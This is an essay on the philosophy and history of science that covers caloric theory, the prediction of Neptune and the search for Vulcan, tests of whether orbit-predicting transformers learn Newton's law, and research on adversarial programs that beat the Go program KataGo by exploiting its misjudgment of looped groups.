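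Rumford had come close to the mechanical equivalent of heat without knowing it. If his machine used the power of one horse, at the standard rate of 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, his figures for the boiling water give about 1,000 foot-pounds of work to heat a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. But he had not measured the work, so he could not show that there was a fixed rate between work and heat.

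Joule obtained nearly the same figure from the friction of mercury and of cast iron as from that of water. If friction squeezes out caloric that a material already contains, it is hard to see why such different materials should release the same amount for the same work. Joule also let compressed air expand into an empty vessel, with both vessels standing in water, and the temperature of the water did not change. This went against the caloric account of gases, because the air should have cooled if expansion by itself makes caloric latent. On Joule's view, the air should not have cooled, since it had nothing to push against and did no work. He also used his figure to calculate how much compression warms air, and Finn reports that the result confirmed Laplace's explanation of the speed of sound.

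For a few years, physicists seemed to have to choose between Joule and Carnot, because if all the heat reaches the condenser, as Carnot assumed, none of it can turn into work, as Joule claimed. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius resolved the conflict in 1850 by keeping Carnot's result and dropping the conservation of heat. In his account, an engine that takes in 100 units of heat and does 20 units of work delivers 80 units of heat to the condenser.

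Clausius also had to replace Carnot's proof. Suppose the better engine again takes 100 units of heat, does 30 units of work and delivers 70 units of heat to the condenser. All 30 units of work are used to run the reversible engine backwards. That engine does 20 units of work per 100 units of heat, so in reverse it takes 120 units from the condenser and returns 150 to the furnace. Altogether, 50 units of heat have moved from the cold condenser to the hot furnace, and nothing else has changed. Clausius ruled this out by assuming that heat does not move from cold to hot by itself, which became one form of the second law of thermodynamics.

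The new theory also implied that the specific heat of a gram of air hardly depends on its pressure, which contradicted Delaroche and Bérard's celebrated measurement. In 1853 the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault reported measurements that agreed with the new theory. Physicists now had a rival theory that kept the successes of caloric, explained Rumford's boiling water, and had predicted Regnault's result.

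### Did the successes depend on the fluid?

Laudan put caloric on a list of theories that were successful but false, and argued that success is therefore no sign of truth. Psillos replies in *Resisting the pessimistic induction* (1999) that we should ask which parts of a theory produced its successes. A hypothesis deserves credit for a prediction if the theory could not yield the prediction without it and any available replacement would be ad hoc. He argues that the hypothesis of a material fluid fails this test. The laws of calorimetry, Laplace's treatment of sound and Carnot's result did not need it, and later physicists kept them.

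Psillos adds that leading scientists were cautious about the fluid, so he is not simply giving credit in hindsight to whatever survived. Lavoisier, for example, wrote in his 1789 textbook that it was enough to think of caloric as whatever makes the particles of matter separate, without supposing it to be a real substance. But he also listed it among the elements in the same book.

In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, Chang (2003) rejects Psillos's account of the history. He argues that later-rejected beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes, and that a claim's survival from one theory to the next does not show that it is true. Stanford (2003) calls the victories of defences like Psillos's "Pyrrhic". Votsis and Schurz take a middle position. They think the caloric theory got certain relations right, such as that more heat means more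 outward pressure and hence a larger volume, and that only these relations survived. They object that Chang does not discuss their examples, expansion and latent heat.

The 1823 calculation of the speed of sound supports Psillos because it needed little more than a measured ratio, but the 1816 calculation supports Chang because it depended on a false belief about how much caloric air contains. Which side Carnot's result supports depends largely on what counts as an available alternative. His proof required the false assumption that heat is conserved, which calorists believed because they thought of heat as a substance. Clausius showed 26 years later that another assumption would do, but in 1824 a physicist who gave up the conservation of heat would have had no proof of Carnot's result. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that historians can settle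 the dispute by checking each side's account of what Black and Lavoisier said about whether heat is material. That would help show how firmly the two men believed in caloric, but not whether the derivations needed it.

Physicists may not have given up caloric entirely. In *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, Myrvold (2019) warns that dropping a word can hide how much of a theory survives, and asks what we would now say if physicists had kept the term. Carnot was right that something passes through an ideal engine without loss, but it is entropy, which here is the heat divided by the absolute temperature. If a reversible engine takes in 100 units of heat at 400 kelvin and delivers 80 units at 320 kelvin, 100/400 and 80/320 both equal 0.25, so the same amount of entropy enters and leaves. But friction creates entropy, so even if we interpret caloric as entropy,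 it would not be conserved in Rumford's cannon.

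## Newtonian gravity, Neptune and the missing planet Vulcan

Isaac Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687. According to the law, any two bodies attract each other with a force GMm/r², where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If only the Sun pulled on a planet, the planet would follow the same ellipse for ever, as in Kepler's laws. The other planets also pull on it, so its path slowly changes. By the nineteenth century, astronomers could calculate these changes very precisely.

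Uranus and Mercury nevertheless departed from their calculated paths. In both cases the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and proposed that unseen matter was responsible, which was correct only for Uranus.

### The irregular motion of Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but other astronomers had recorded it as a star as early as 1690. As Krajnović (2016) recounts in *The contrivance of Neptune*, nobody could find an orbit that fitted both the old observations and the new ones. Alexis Bouvard, who published tables of the planet's motion in 1821, blamed the old observations. But Uranus soon departed from his tables, and by the 1840s the errors were about 50 to 100 arcseconds. Astronomers could easily measure errors of this size, though 100 arcseconds is only about a twentieth of the Moon's width.

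Some people suggested that a comet had struck Uranus, that a thin medium was slowing it down, or that it had a massive moon. None of these ideas fitted the observations, which covered more than a century. That left two possibilities. Newton's law might not hold exactly so far from the Sun, though Le Verrier never doubted the law, or an unknown planet might be pulling on Uranus.

### How Le Verrier found Neptune

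Astronomers usually started with a planet's mass and orbit and calculated its effect on other planets. Le Verrier had to work backwards from the effect on Uranus to the mass and orbit of an unknown planet. He also did not know the true orbit of Uranus, because astronomers had fitted it to positions that the unknown planet had already disturbed. According to Krajnović, Neptune's pull would account for a deviation of almost 550 arcseconds, but in the early 1800s a small error in this fitted orbit cancelled most of it.

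Le Verrier proceeded roughly as follows:

1. He calculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus and subtracted them from its observed motion.
2. He assumed that the unknown planet moved in the same plane as the others, at a distance given by the Titius–Bode rule. In this rule, planets lie at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Uranus fits n = 6, and n = 7 gives 38.8.
3. He adjusted the planet's mass, its position and the orbit of Uranus until the calculated deviations matched the remaining ones as closely as possible.

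He needed to assume a distance because a heavy planet far away and a lighter one closer in can have much the same effect on Uranus.

In June 1846 Le Verrier predicted the planet's position to within about 10 degrees, and at the end of August he published a better estimate. French observers showed little interest, so he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September and searched that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. Galle read out the positions of stars while d'Arrest checked them against a new chart, until they found one that wasn't on it. It had moved by the next night, which confirmed that it was a planet.

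Le Verrier had predicted a longitude of 325°58′, and Neptune was at 326°57′, so he was wrong by just under one degree. A random guess along the zodiac would come that close about once in 180 tries.

John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician, had independently made similar calculations but did not publish them until after the discovery. His predictions varied by about 20 degrees. James Challis searched for the planet from Cambridge and recorded it twice in early August without recognising it.

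### An accurate position from a wrong orbit

Astronomers soon found that Neptune's orbit was quite different from the predicted orbits. The table uses Krajnović's figures, with distances in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Distance when discovered | 33 | 32 | about 30 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
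| Period in years | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (Neptune = 1) | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1 |

Le Verrier's prediction of where to look for Neptune did not depend much on the false Titius–Bode rule. Both predicted orbits came closest to Neptune's real one in the years when Neptune was disturbing Uranus most, and the overestimated masses partly made up for the overestimated distances. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery "a happy accident". This was too harsh, and Peirce himself changed his mind after he calculated Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon Triton and found that it could account for the deviations of Uranus.

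Checking the mass mattered because an astronomer can find a planet by accident while looking for a different one. In the early twentieth century, Percival Lowell thought that a ninth planet caused further irregularities in the motions of Uranus and Neptune. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto at the observatory where Lowell had organised the search. Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo (2024), in *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited*, simulated the solar system with and without Pluto. They found that Pluto shifts Neptune's position by only a few thousandths of an arcsecond over a whole orbit, so it could not have caused the irregularities Lowell claimed. They used the same method to find that Neptune had shifted Uranus's position by about half an arcminute by 1832, which agrees with observations at the time.

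### Mercury's unexplained advance

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun in the same direction as the planet, mainly because the other planets pull on Mercury. Le Verrier published a theory of Mercury's motion in the 1840s, but it did not closely match the planet's 1848 transit across the face of the Sun. *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) quotes his response that he could not tell whether the fault lay in the calculations or in what astronomers knew about the solar system.

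He therefore redid the calculations much more carefully and in 1859 compared them with 397 observations from Paris and 14 transits, which fixed Mercury's position to within about an arcsecond. The perihelion was advancing 38 arcseconds a century faster than he could explain. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb obtained 42.95 arcseconds a century with better data. The table compares Le Verrier's figures with later ones by G. M. Clemence, which Berche and Medina (2024) reproduce in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*.

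| Source of the advance | Le Verrier (arcseconds a century) | Clemence (arcseconds a century) |
|---|---|---|
| Venus | 280.6 | 277.9 |
| Earth | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Jupiter | 152.6 | 153.6 |
| Other planets | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Unexplained | 38 | 42.6 |

(Observers on the Earth see a further 5,026 arcseconds a century because the Earth's own axis slowly changes direction.)

Making Venus about 14% heavier would have accounted for the missing 38 arcseconds. But astronomers could also estimate the mass of Venus from the slowly changing tilt of the Earth's axis. One such estimate, given in Laskar (2017), *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, differs by only 3% from the mass Le Verrier derived from Mercury's motion in the 1840s. A much heavier Venus would not have matched the estimate from the Earth's axis.

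Le Verrier concluded that unknown matter must lie inside Mercury's orbit. A single planet would have to be about as large as Mercury, and he thought astronomers would probably have noticed one that size, so he also suggested a belt of small bodies.

### What a careful observer could have known in 1860

In December 1859 Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a small black dot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, questioned him closely and was convinced. In January 1860 Le Verrier announced the discovery of a planet, soon known as Vulcan. He calculated from Lescarbault's rough measurements that it circled the Sun every 19 days and 17 hours.

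The form of the Vulcan hypothesis gave a careful observer no reason to reject it. Le Verrier had again kept Newton's law and added an unseen mass, an approach that had worked for Uranus 14 years earlier. The hypothesis was also testable rather than ad hoc, since a planet inside Mercury's orbit should sometimes cross the Sun and should be visible near it during a total eclipse. No one had a rival theory of gravity that explained the advance of Mercury's perihelion.

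But the evidence for Vulcan was much weaker than for Neptune. Le Verrier had predicted Neptune's position before anyone looked for it, whereas he worked out Vulcan's orbit from a sighting one amateur had already reported. Emmanuel Liais, a French astronomer in Brazil, said he had been watching the Sun at the same time as the amateur, with a more powerful telescope, and had seen nothing.

Lescarbault's dot was also too small to explain Mercury's advance, since a planet of that size would have had about a seventeenth of Mercury's mass. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that, even in the most favourable orbit, Vulcan would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass to produce the advance. That is about 27 times the mass of the body Lescarbault reported, and people could have seen such a planet even in antiquity. Le Verrier had already estimated that a single planet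 would have to be about as large as Mercury, which pointed to the same problem. In 1860 it was reasonable to search for matter near the Sun, but not to announce that Lescarbault had found the cause of the advance.

### The searches for Vulcan

Other people soon reported sightings, some of them from many years earlier. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) cites an 1879 list of supposed transits of unknown bodies between 1761 and 1865. Le Verrier used new reports to adjust Vulcan's orbit and predict dates for further transits, so observers could test his adjustments. When nothing appeared, he adjusted the orbit again, but his new predictions also failed.

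A total eclipse gave astronomers a better chance, because the Moon blocks the Sun's glare for a few minutes. During the eclipse of July 1878, two experienced American observers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, each reported two unknown objects near the Sun, but the positions they gave did not agree. Their critic C. H. F. Peters pointed out that Watson's improvised method of recording positions was so imprecise that he could have mistaken a known star for a planet.

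Photography later allowed astronomers to check their plates after an eclipse was over. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) reports that expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 were made partly to search for Vulcan. After photographing all three eclipses, William Campbell and Charles Perrine of the Lick Observatory declared the observational side of the problem closed. They had found no planet that could explain Mercury's motion, but this did not show what the cause was.

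### Dust and an altered law

Some astronomers proposed that the missing mass was spread out as dust or small bodies, which would be harder to see than a planet. But breaking up a mass increases the surface that reflects sunlight. If matter with the mass of Mercury consisted of rocky grains one millimetre in radius, their combined cross-section would be about eight times the area of a sphere centred on the Sun with half the radius of Mercury's orbit. That much dust would shine brilliantly or hide much of the Sun, but the dust actually there produces only a faint glow, the zodiacal light. Larger lumps would reflect less, but even lumps a kilometre in radius would have a combined cross-section thousands of times Mercury's.

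Others modified Newton's law itself. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance as 1/rⁿ, with n = 2.00000016 instead of 2. For a nearly circular orbit and an n slightly above 2, the perihelion advances by π(n − 2) radians in each orbit. With Hall's value, this is 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the about 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century.

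Hall had chosen the exponent to produce this number, so the agreement was no evidence for his law. The law could still be tested on other planets, because it implies the same advance per orbit for all of them. Venus's perihelion would advance an extra 17 arcseconds a century and the Earth's 10. Berche and Medina report that Hall's exponent worsened the results for the other planets, and this ruled it out.

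### Einstein's explanation

Albert Einstein arrived at a new theory of gravity by trying to make gravitation compatible with his 1905 special theory of relativity, not by studying the failed searches for Vulcan. From 1907 he relied on the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. In general relativity, which he completed in 1915, mass curves space and time, and planets follow paths that depend on this curvature.

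The effect on an orbit comes from one extra term. Let u be 1/r, φ the angle the planet has travelled around the Sun, e the eccentricity of its orbit, a its average distance from the Sun (half the length of the ellipse), and p = a(1 − e²).

1. Newton's law gives d²u/dφ² + u = 1/p. The solution is u = (1 + e cos φ)/p, which repeats after every full turn, so the perihelion stays where it is.
2. General relativity adds 3GMu²/c² to the right-hand side, where M is the Sun's mass and c the speed of light. The term is tiny, so we can put Newton's solution for u into it. One part of the result is 6GMe cos φ/(c²p²), which varies in step with the orbit, so its effect builds up.
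3. The solution is then close to u = (1 + e cos[(1 − k)φ])/p, with k = 3GM/(c²p).
4. The planet returns to perihelion when (1 − k)φ = 2π, so it must travel about 2πk further than a full turn. The advance per orbit is therefore 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)).

For the Sun, GM/c² is 1,477 metres, and for Mercury, a(1 − e²) is 55.46 billion metres. The advance is 6π × 1,477 / 55,460,000,000, or 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. That is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43.0 arcseconds over the 415.2 orbits Mercury completes in a century. Einstein presented his result to the Prussian Academy on 18 November 1915, when astronomers put the unexplained advance at 45 ± 5 arcseconds per century.

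Unlike Hall, Einstein had no number to adjust to fit Mercury, because astronomers and physicists had already measured every quantity in his formula. The formula also predicts smaller effects farther from the Sun. For Venus it gives 8.6 arcseconds a century, about half of what Hall's law requires, and for the Earth it gives 3.8, about a third.

However, Mercury had played some part in Einstein's choice of theory. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe how Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested an earlier version in 1913. They first calculated a perihelion motion of 1,821 arcseconds a century, and Einstein noted beside it that he had checked the result independently. But they had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, which made the result a hundred times too large. The correct result for that version was 18 arcseconds, less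 than half of what they needed.

Einstein did not treat this as a refutation and kept working on the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn think he was right, because a theory that explained part of the advance was disappointing but not in serious trouble. After abandoning it, Einstein listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons. The advance of 43 arcseconds was therefore not quite a novel prediction, although he had not built it into the new theory.

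The bending of starlight by the Sun was a clearer test, because nobody had yet measured it. General relativity predicted that light grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the figure Einstein had calculated in 1911. British expeditions to the 1919 eclipse reported reasonably good agreement, though Ni notes that no such measurement before 1960 was accurate to better than 10 to 20%. Some opponents of general relativity continued to promote Vulcan, and a few later eclipse expeditions looked for it.

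## AI models that predict orbits without Newton's laws

Kepler's ellipses gave accurate positions for the planets, but astronomers needed Newton's law of gravitation for new problems, such as finding an unseen planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them. The model predicted positions almost perfectly. When the researchers adapted it to predict forces, its answers did not follow Newton's law or any other sensible one.

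### Training on simulated orbits

The model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Vafa and colleagues used positions instead of text. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. They simulated ten million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of 1,000 positions, observed either a week or six months apart. The transformer had 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

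On systems outside the training data, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved. At 100 steps, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. The data had no irregularities like those that led Le Verrier to Neptune, and a model could predict every position from Kepler's laws without representing force.

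### How the inductive bias probe works

Many curves fit the same points, so a model that predicts new points must favour some curves over others. This preference is its inductive bias. The inductive bias probe tests whether a model's preferences match a postulated law.

The simplest case in the paper is an agent that moves along a line of up to five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2. The probe has four steps:

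1. Train a model to predict the agent's next move.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model further on 100 sequences labelled by where they end. This further training is called fine-tuning.
3. Check whether the model gives the same label to new sequences that end at the same position, and whether it separates sequences that end at different ones.
4. Start again from the original model with new random labels, 100 times in all.

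For orbits, the equivalent of the agent's position is the system's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In Newton's mechanics, these determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which each label was a simple function of the state, and fine-tuned the transformer on each. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

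### Five formulas for gravity

The researchers then tested whether the transformer could predict force, which Newton's law gives directly. They fine-tuned it on the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system and had it predict the force at the other points. Its predictions were poor, although the oracle did well with the same number of examples.

They also tested predictions of the force's strength across 10,000 simulated systems. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so no model could work out the force from positions alone. The researchers therefore included two correct force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary. They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of 1,000 predictions each. In the table, r is the distance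 and m₁ and m₂ are the two masses.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant | Does the force depend on distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² | Yes |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | Yes |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | No |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | No |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Yes |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | No |

Three of the formulas leave out distance. They also let the force vary by less than a factor of two, even though the simulated planets' masses alone ranged over a factor of 10,000. The force varies so little because the cosine of any number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search did not cause these errors.

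Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table is good evidence that no short formula describes the model's predictions, but weaker evidence that the model contains several laws, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned model and symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow none.

Simplifying the task to two bodies of similar mass in each system did not help much, and the search returned m₁/eʳ instead of Newton's law. The researchers also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor, even though their training text contained plenty of physics. The test covered only five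 solar systems and is weak evidence about newer models.

### Othello and the limits of the probe

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on records of the board game Othello, and each network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but still allowed the same legal next moves as the real board. The probe gave a similar result. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.63 for telling apart boards with different legal moves, but 0.46 for telling apart boards with the same legal moves. The networks seem to have learned roughly as much about the board as they needed to predict moves.

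A model can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful. Training the transformer on Othello games did not improve its probe scores, and its score for telling boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62. But the same training raised its accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%.

### Three changes to the model

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to how the model received and used positions. They made three changes.

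The first was spatial smoothness. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn from the data that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the original trained model and found that it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. A network that cannot recover distances accurately cannot calculate a force that depends on distance. Using fewer bins helped, as did entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

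The second change, spatial stability, addressed a problem that ordinary numbers caused. When a model predicts a long stretch of orbit, it uses each prediction as input for the next, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to handle imperfect inputs. With this change, ordinary numbers gave more accurate orbits than bins at every amount of training data they tried.

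The third change, temporal locality, limited how many past positions the network could use. To see what the network had learned, the researchers looked for combinations of its internal activity that matched either the force or the shape of the ellipse. The table shows how closely they matched, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
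| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Geometry suggests why the number of positions matters. If the Sun is at the origin, every point (x, y) on a planet's ellipse satisfies r = p − ax − by, where r is the distance from the Sun and p, a and b are constants. Three positions are enough to find the constants, and more positions average out errors. A network with 100 positions can therefore fit the ellipse and predict further points on it.

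Two positions are too few for this, but they are enough for Newton's method. Let **r**₀, **r**₁ and **r**₂ be the planet's positions at equal short intervals Δt. Then, approximately,

**r**₂ = 2**r**₁ − **r**₀ − (Δt)² GM **r**₁/r₁³.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the Sun's pull. In the training data, GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. With these values, a planet on a circle of radius 1 could move from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. A straight line would then take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network that sees only two positions needs some equivalent of the pull to predict the third accurately.

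The first result therefore did not show that transformers in general cannot represent forces. But fixing how the networks treated space was not enough to produce a force law, because the network with a long memory still fitted ellipses. That network also predicted orbits more accurately than the one with a short memory, so anyone choosing between them by predictive accuracy would have rejected the network that represented the force better.

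The follow-up by Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier by giving every system the same central mass, whereas the star's mass varied tenfold in the original simulations. When the mass is unknown, two positions do not determine the pull, so the same remedy would probably not work without changes. The follow-up also used a different test, which looked for the force in a network's internal activity. Finding it there does not show that the network would use it on a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe measures. The survey *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) warns that different tests of whether a model has learned the structure of a domain can lead to different conclusions.

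In a later experiment closer to the original test, reported in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several orbit-predicting transformers on 25 force values per orbit. They scored the predicted directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, so a perfect score is 1. The plain transformer averaged 0.34, equivalent to an error of about 70 degrees. The best variant used positions relative to the star and an extra training objective about how each body moves from one moment to the next. It reached 0.54, but they had trained it only once for this test. A different variant predicted positions best, so here too accurate orbits did not guarantee the best force predictions.

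### The comparison with Ptolemy

Commentators soon compared the orbit model with Ptolemaic astronomy. Still Water's *AI Planetary World Model Error (Harvard/MIT)* likens the complexity of neural networks to that of Earth-centred models with as many as 80 epicycles. The comparison relies on the popular story of accumulating epicycles, for which Gingerich found no evidence. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* also repeats the story, but calls the transformer "even less principled than Ptolemy", because Ptolemy at least began from the idea that heavenly motions are circular.

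Ptolemy's models and the transformer were both successful in a narrow way. Ptolemy's models predicted the planets' directions in the sky well but did not determine the relative sizes of their orbits. The transformer predicted positions well, but its training never required it to get forces right.

But Ptolemy had a theory. He used the same equant rule for Mars every night, and anyone could work out what his arrangement implied about something new, such as the phases of Venus. The transformer came with no stated theory, so researchers had to infer one from its outputs, and the formulas they found contradicted one another. It also has no core claim that is shielded from revision, because when a prediction fails during training, the procedure changes whichever parameters reduce the error. Vafa and colleagues describe what such models learn as "task-specific heuristics", rules of thumb that work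 for one task and fail on others. If they are right, the orbit model is less coherent than Ptolemy's theory or even any one chemist's version of phlogiston. The network that fitted ellipses had a more coherent structure, but its ellipses were correct.

The model already predicted positions very accurately, so more checks on them would not have exposed the gap. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa makes the same point about Kepler and Newton, whose models worked equally well on one task but differed in what they could do on new ones. Testing the transformer on forces exposed the gap, and even someone who had never heard of Newton's law could have seen that the five formulas conflicted. But the researchers needed that law to calculate the forces for fine-tuning, and the probe also requires them to specify in advance the structure they are looking for.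 An astronomer in 1610 could have checked the model's positions against the sky, but would have had no force values for fine-tuning it.

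## Superhuman Go programs with a systematic error

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was far stronger than any human player, but it misjudged one kind of position so badly that a program weaker than most amateurs could beat it in almost every game. KataGo made this error at the task it was trained for, unlike the orbit models, which failed at a task their training had never covered.

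In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever holds more of the board wins.

### How KataGo learns

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo as a program that learns only from games against itself. Training repeats four steps:

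1. For any position, a neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning.
2. A search explores possible continuations. It uses the move probabilities to decide where to look, and the same network evaluates each position it reaches. Each position explored counts as a visit.
3. KataGo chooses a move, favouring those with the most visits.
4. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities resemble the results of the search and its estimates match who won.

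The better network then guides the next round of games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the 2022 version was superhuman with more than 128 visits per move.

An error can survive self-play because both players share it, even though an idealised form of self-play would in theory end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Suppose the network wrongly rates a group as safe. Its owner does not defend it and the opponent does not attack it, so the group is still on the board when the game ends. The owner wins, and training on that result reinforces the network's rating. If such groups are also rare, there are few games in which a player might capture one by chance.

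*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) looked for this kind of false confirmation in a similar program. It counted positions in which the player to move was objectively losing but went on to win the self-play game, and concluded that these wins corrupt the training data. The remedy it tested did not always reduce their number.

Searching further ahead should help, because the search may reach the capture itself, where the rules decide and not the network. But the network also steers the search. At each step, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

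V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimate for the positions explored after c, from the point of view of the player to move, and P(c) is the network's probability for c. N is the number of visits to the current position, n(c) is the number of those visits that continued with c, and α is a constant. If all moves look equally good, the visits end up roughly proportional to the probabilities. A move with a probability of 0.1% then gets about 4 visits out of 4,096. If a capture takes three such moves, only about one visit in a billion follows all three.

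### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a new program to play against frozen copies of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal parameters. The new program learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Since it started with random parameters, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

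Their first opponent won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to pass too early. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing was safe, and the opponent lost every game.

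The researchers then repeated the training against this defended version and got a different opponent, which beat KataGo by capturing groups of stones that form a closed loop. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. To train it, they used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, and fewer than 2% as many games.

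The opponent ranked at about novice level on a public server and lost to one of the researchers, himself a novice. It beat KataGo only because it could steer the program into positions that the program misjudged.

### The misjudged loops

In a typical game, the opponent played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the opponent placed a few stones that looked lost. KataGo surrounded them with stones that joined into a loop. Over more than 100 moves, the opponent enclosed the loop from outside. KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move until move 189, and Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played for only a few months might have found it.

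KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a loop, the information could return to its starting point and the network could count the same liberties again, so the group would look much safer than it is. This is still a hypothesis, but Wang and colleagues found good evidence that the loop itself matters. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the loop. The change affected the score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

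KataGo's judgements were therefore not fully consistent, and comparing its judgements of the right pair of positions would have shown this. But the researchers built their pairs after the opponent had drawn attention to loops. More search, which in effect compares the estimate for a position with estimates for later ones, was a less reliable check. Of ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it preferred a winning move in two with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. In five harder positions, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

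Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the opponent's games and learned to win the same way without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's error. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat. People using the method have since beaten both, as well as several others. If these programs had agreed that a loop was safe, their agreement would have been weak evidence that it was.

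### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with such loops, many of which he had chosen by hand. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the repaired networks and trained new opponents against them in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table combines their figures with those of Wang and colleagues.

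| KataGo network | Opponent | KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original loop attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original loop attack | 1,600 | 0% |
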